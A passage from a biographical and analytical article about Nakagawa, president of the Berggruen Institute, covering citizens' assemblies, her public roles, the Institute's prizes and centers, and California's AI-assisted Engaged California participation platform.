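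The small number of people who can take part is another problem for the idea of a cure. Even if France held a thousand conventions of this size every year, it would need almost 300 years to give every adult one turn. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from people who only hear about the assemblies and trust them more than they trust parliament, as Nakagawa argued in the Flaunt interview. The essay offers little evidence on that point.

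### What happened to the end-of-life bill

Macron asked for a legislative framework by the end of the summer of 2023. The government did not present a bill until April 2024, and it lapsed two months later when Macron dissolved the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament. The Assembly first approved a bill on assisted dying in May 2025, by 305 votes to 199, more than two years after the convention reported.

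The delay is relevant to the main objection to citizens' assemblies, that they lack accountability. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argued in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving such groups the power to decide would require everyone else to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot vote out. A random sample may resemble the public at first, but after weeks of study its members no longer think as the public does, and the public has not heard the arguments that changed their minds.

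The usual reply is that assemblies should advise and leave the decision to people who are accountable for it, or to voters. In Ireland, for example, a citizens' assembly recommended a change on abortion, and voters approved it in a 2018 referendum. Nakagawa and Ehsassi also take this position, writing that assemblies "complement existing representative structures". This is more cautious than Nakagawa's statement in the interview, "have those people decide".

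This answers Lafont fairly well, but it makes the result easy for governments to ignore. Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they graded the government's response at about 3 out of 10. The essay quotes a former member who valued personal growth more than policy change, but does not mention those grades. A government that asks people for months of work and then drops much of it could easily damage the trust that assemblies are supposed to restore.

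### Commissions, panels and op-eds

Much of Nakagawa's other public work in these years was bringing people together. She facilitated a discussion on citizens' assemblies between Fishkin and the journalist Joe Mathews, announced in Villa Aurora & Thomas Mann House's *The Democratic Potential of Citizens’ Assemblies*. According to the announcement, Petaluma had just set up California's first municipal assembly, to advise on the future of the city's fairground. She also took part in a Berggruen Institute meeting with people who run such assemblies and scholars who study them.

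In 2018 Nakagawa joined the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity, which studied foreign interference in elections. Its chairs were Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, and Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, and Joe Biden was a member. The Institute lists Nakagawa among the "members and advisors". She was probably an advisor, because its list of other members, most of them former senior officials, does not include her. After a meeting in Copenhagen, the commission warned that governments were preparing for "the last disinformation campaign, rather than the next", as The Washington Times (2018) reported. Her own project was broader than the commission's work, since it dealt with the effects of social media even when no foreign government interferes.

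The Institute's list of items "by" Nakagawa includes one on whether the United States should abolish ICE, its immigration enforcement agency. Berggruen Institute's *Pro/Con Debate* (2018) shows that she moderated a debate on the question, which is not evidence of her own view.

In spring 2021, Biden proposed $10 billion for a Civilian Climate Corps that would employ young people. In *Establishing a climate service program is crucial*, published in The Hill, Nakagawa called this a substantial down payment but too small, and wanted young people to help lead the corps. The idea came partly from the program's 2020 report, which had proposed a Youth Environment Service. The Institute was organizing assemblies where young people would design a service program, and it planned to pass their proposals to policymakers.

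To show that young people would join, she cited a survey in which 44 percent of young Americans said they were interested in national service. Such interest is a weak predictor of how many would sign up for a year of modestly paid work. Congress left the corps out of its 2022 climate law. Biden started a smaller American Climate Corps in 2023, and Trump ended it in January 2025.

Her later commentary turned to foreign affairs. In a video on the war in Ukraine, she discussed two possible futures for the world's democracies. The Berggruen Institute also lists a German op-ed whose title translates as "To protect freedom, the West must be willing to take risks". In 2023 she wrote about US-China tensions for The Indian Express, under a headline to the effect that America's internal divisions benefit China.

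## President of the Berggruen Institute and her other current roles

Nakagawa was still executive vice president when The Indian Express published her article on US-China tensions. A Berggruen Institute newsletter from about the summer of 2023 gives that title, as does the author note on the Noema essay she wrote with Ehsassi that year. The earliest dated evidence of her presidency is the Berggruen Institute's *Planetary Summit 2024 Agenda*, the program of a conference in Venice on November 22–24, 2024. She therefore became president between the newsletter and the conference, which were nearly a year and a half apart.

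The Institute does not seem to have announced the appointment, though it announced Craig Calhoun's in 2016. Her pay is a slight hint that the promotion came late in this period or was mainly a change of title. Tax filings on ProPublica show that her salary rose by almost 8 percent in 2023, to $285,114. It rose by less than 1 percent in 2024, to $287,566, according to Grantable. A promotion early in 2024 would probably have brought a bigger raise.

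She was still president in 2026. The Berggruen Institute listed her in that role on its website in March, and the Democracy & Culture Foundation, where she sits on the board of governors, did the same in September.

### How the senior staff divide the work

Nicolas Berggruen remains the unpaid chairman, presents the Institute's prizes and speaks for it in press releases. Nathan Gardels, the other founder, is a senior adviser and edits Noema. Song Bing, a senior vice president, directs the China Center, and Lorenzo Marsili directs the European one.

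The boundary between Nakagawa's job and Nils Gilman's is less clear. The Hoover Institution's *Oral History Interview with Nils Gilman* (2025) describes him as chief operating officer and executive vice president, and says he directs the Institute's day-to-day activities and leads its research. He had taken over Nakagawa's old title and apparently much of the work that went with it. In 2023 he earned $396,728, about 40 percent more than she did.

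The Berggruen Institute biography on the Democracy & Culture Foundation's website lists much the same duties for Nakagawa as president as she had as executive vice president, plus building the team. It is poor evidence of what she does now, because the text probably dates from about 2020, with only her title changed since. It mentions Noema, which started that year, but not the Planetary program, which appears in her biography from September 2021. She may handle strategy, money and staffing while Gilman runs research and daily work, but this is a guess.

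### The Institute's centers and projects

The Institute took in $23.7 million in 2023, almost all of it from contributions, and spent $18.8 million. Its Los Angeles center publishes Noema and Futurology, a weekly podcast that began in 2025. Studio B, the unit that produces the podcast, also works with the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences to bring scientists, technologists and philosophers together with filmmakers. The Institute says it does this because Hollywood influences the stories through which people understand the world. AI has become a large part of the work with filmmakers. Studio B is a founding sponsor of the Creative Coalition on AI, and the Institute's *Archive* lists recent reports on AI and copyright and on Hollywood's rules for using AI.

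The Beijing center, at Peking University, runs projects on subjects such as AI and Chinese philosophy. The Institute dates its European center to 2024, although it was already holding talks and workshops in Venice in 2023.

In a press release dated November 17, 2026, the Berggruen Institute named Thomas Nagel, the American philosopher best known for the 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", the latest winner of its $1 million philosophy prize. Michael Sandel won in 2025. The prize is supposed to be annual, but the Institute lists no winner for 2024.

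In 2016, a jury that included the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah chose the first winner, according to the Berggruen Institute. Now an independent committee nominates candidates and the Institute selects the winner, which gives its leaders more control over the result.

In February 2024 the Institute added an essay competition, with entries in English and Chinese. The Berggruen Institute's *2024 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition Winners* (2024) compares it to the Dijon academy's 1750 competition, which made Jean-Jacques Rousseau famous. In the first year, two winners in each language shared $25,000. One of them, the astrophysicist Adam Frank, argued that people should think of climate change as a problem of bringing technology and society into balance with the rest of life on Earth. The prize has since doubled to $50,000 per language. The 2025 topic was consciousness,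 and the 2026 topic is whether civilization is at another turning point like the "Axial Age", the period in the first millennium BCE when several of the world's major philosophies and religions took shape.

### Nakagawa at the Planetary Summit

As of March 2026, the Institute's list of Nakagawa's work has no essay or op-ed from after her promotion to president. It includes a video of her discussing the essay competition, but the press release about the first winners quotes Berggruen.

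Her clearest contribution to the Institute's ideas in this period was at the Planetary Summit, held in Venice in November 2024. "The Planetary" is the Institute's name for a way of thinking about problems that cross borders, such as climate change, pandemics and space junk. The Institute believes a system of separate nation-states cannot solve these problems. The Berggruen Institute's *Planetary Summit* calls for new governing institutions to deal with them.

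Gilman, who had written a book on the subject with his colleague Jonathan Blake, gave the opening talk, and Gardels opened the second day. Nakagawa spoke in the last session, on practical ways to build such institutions. The other speakers included Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London who studies collective intelligence, and Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department.

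The Institute credits Nakagawa and Laura Ryan with developing the idea of "planetary constituents". It does not define the phrase in its account of the summit, but a constituent is normally someone an institution represents, so they were probably asking whom a planetary institution should answer to. That question would fit Nakagawa's earlier argument, in the Flaunt interview, that people find nearby governments more legitimate, since a planetary body would be further from them than any government today.

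### Engaged California

While its research moved toward planetary questions, the Institute was also helping to build Engaged California, an online platform where residents discuss state policy. The state's Office of Data and Innovation runs the platform, and the office's *Engaging Californians* describes the program as a collaboration with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington.

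The Berggruen Institute worked on the platform with Carnegie and the governor's office for two years before it launched in February 2025, Gardels writes in *Strengthening The Connective Tissue Of Democracy*. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, helped design it on the model of vTaiwan, an earlier Taiwanese platform. Research centers at Stanford and Harvard were also partners.

Gardels, in *A New Governing Ecosystem Is Evolving*, explains how a discussion works:

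1. The state invites residents to sign up and submit comments and proposals on an issue.
2. AI software sorts the comments, which can number in the thousands, into themes for discussion.
3. Participants discuss the proposals online, with access to expert advice and background information, and then refine and rank them. The software displays opinions as points on a chart, so that people can see where agreement is forming.
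4. Government agencies respond to the proposals that rank highest.

The sorting in the second step strongly affects the outcome, because a proposal that the software merges with a more popular one may never get a separate vote. Tang's design also flags suspiciously similar comments to stop interest groups from flooding the discussion. That check is weaker now that anyone can use a chatbot to write the same demand in many different ways.

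### The fire-recovery pilot

The first trial covered recovery from the fires that destroyed much of Altadena and Pacific Palisades, in the Los Angeles area, in January 2025. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* reports that the state invited more than 3,000 affected residents, who left over 2,500 comments between March and August and cast 3,977 votes on policy options. The comments fell into 19 categories. The residents' top five priorities included burying power lines, urgently improving the water supply in areas likely to burn, and simplifying emergency communications. State, county and city agencies then described what they were doing about each recommendation.

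These numbers make the pilot look bigger than it may have been. If each person voted on several options, as seems likely, a few hundred people could have cast all 3,977 votes. Participation was also voluntary, and people still looking for housing or with poor internet access were probably less likely to take part.

The pilot's effect is also hard to judge. Burying power lines is an obvious request after a fire, and in April 2025, while residents were still commenting, the local utility, Southern California Edison, announced plans to bury many of its lines in the burned areas. An agency's reply to a recommendation is weak evidence that the recommendation made a difference, though Gardels wrote that the platform had "proven itself".

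In *Democracy in Practice*, an essay on participation projects in California, Kentucky and Colorado, Lukensmeyer (2026) found Americans willing to take part in well-designed discussions, but warned that such projects need to be representative and accountable, and that neither is easy.

### The statewide discussion of AI

After a second pilot, the state opened the platform to all Californians on May 7, 2026. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) says the discussion would give residents a stronger voice in AI policy and help assess AI's effects on workers and the economy. The state used surveys and live discussions. Engaged California's *What we heard* says the state tried to reach diverse groups across California.

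The platform has 2,706 participants, or about one in 14,500 Californians. That is plenty for a survey if the participants resemble the population, but far below the scale "commensurate with social networks" that Gardels described at the launch.

Engaged California also differs from the randomly chosen juries Nakagawa favored in the Flaunt interview. An open platform can include many more people, but those with strong opinions or spare time may dominate it unless the state recruits people from missing groups.

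Gardels does not mention Nakagawa in either article, and the Institute credits the work to its Los Angeles center without naming her. Her role in the platform, if any, is unknown.

### Boards and advisory posts

Of Nakagawa's posts outside the Institute, only the one at the Democracy & Culture Foundation has recent support. The others come from older biographies, and she may have left some of them:

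| Organization | Post | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy & Culture Foundation | Board of governors | Foundation's website, September 2026 |
| Center for Media, Technology and Democracy, McGill University | Advisory board | Biography from 2022 |
| Thomas Mann House, Los Angeles | Advisory board | Biography from 2022 |
| Athens Democracy Forum | Advisory board | Biography from 2022 |
| Transformations of the Human | Board | Biography from 2022 |
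| Blueprints and the Values Schools charter organization | Advisory board | Biography from about 2020 |

The 2022 entries come from a Berggruen Institute biography that the Delphi Economic Forum published for that year's conference. The older biography also lists her as a founding member of the Los Angeles chapter of the Awesome Foundation, a network of volunteers who give small grants to local projects.

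Several of these posts overlap or grew out of her work at the Institute. Transformations of the Human began as an Institute program. The Democracy & Culture Foundation organizes the Athens Democracy Forum, so her seat on the foundation's board may have replaced her advisory post at the forum. The Thomas Mann House, a German cultural residence in the novelist's former home, announced the discussion of citizens' assemblies that she facilitated.
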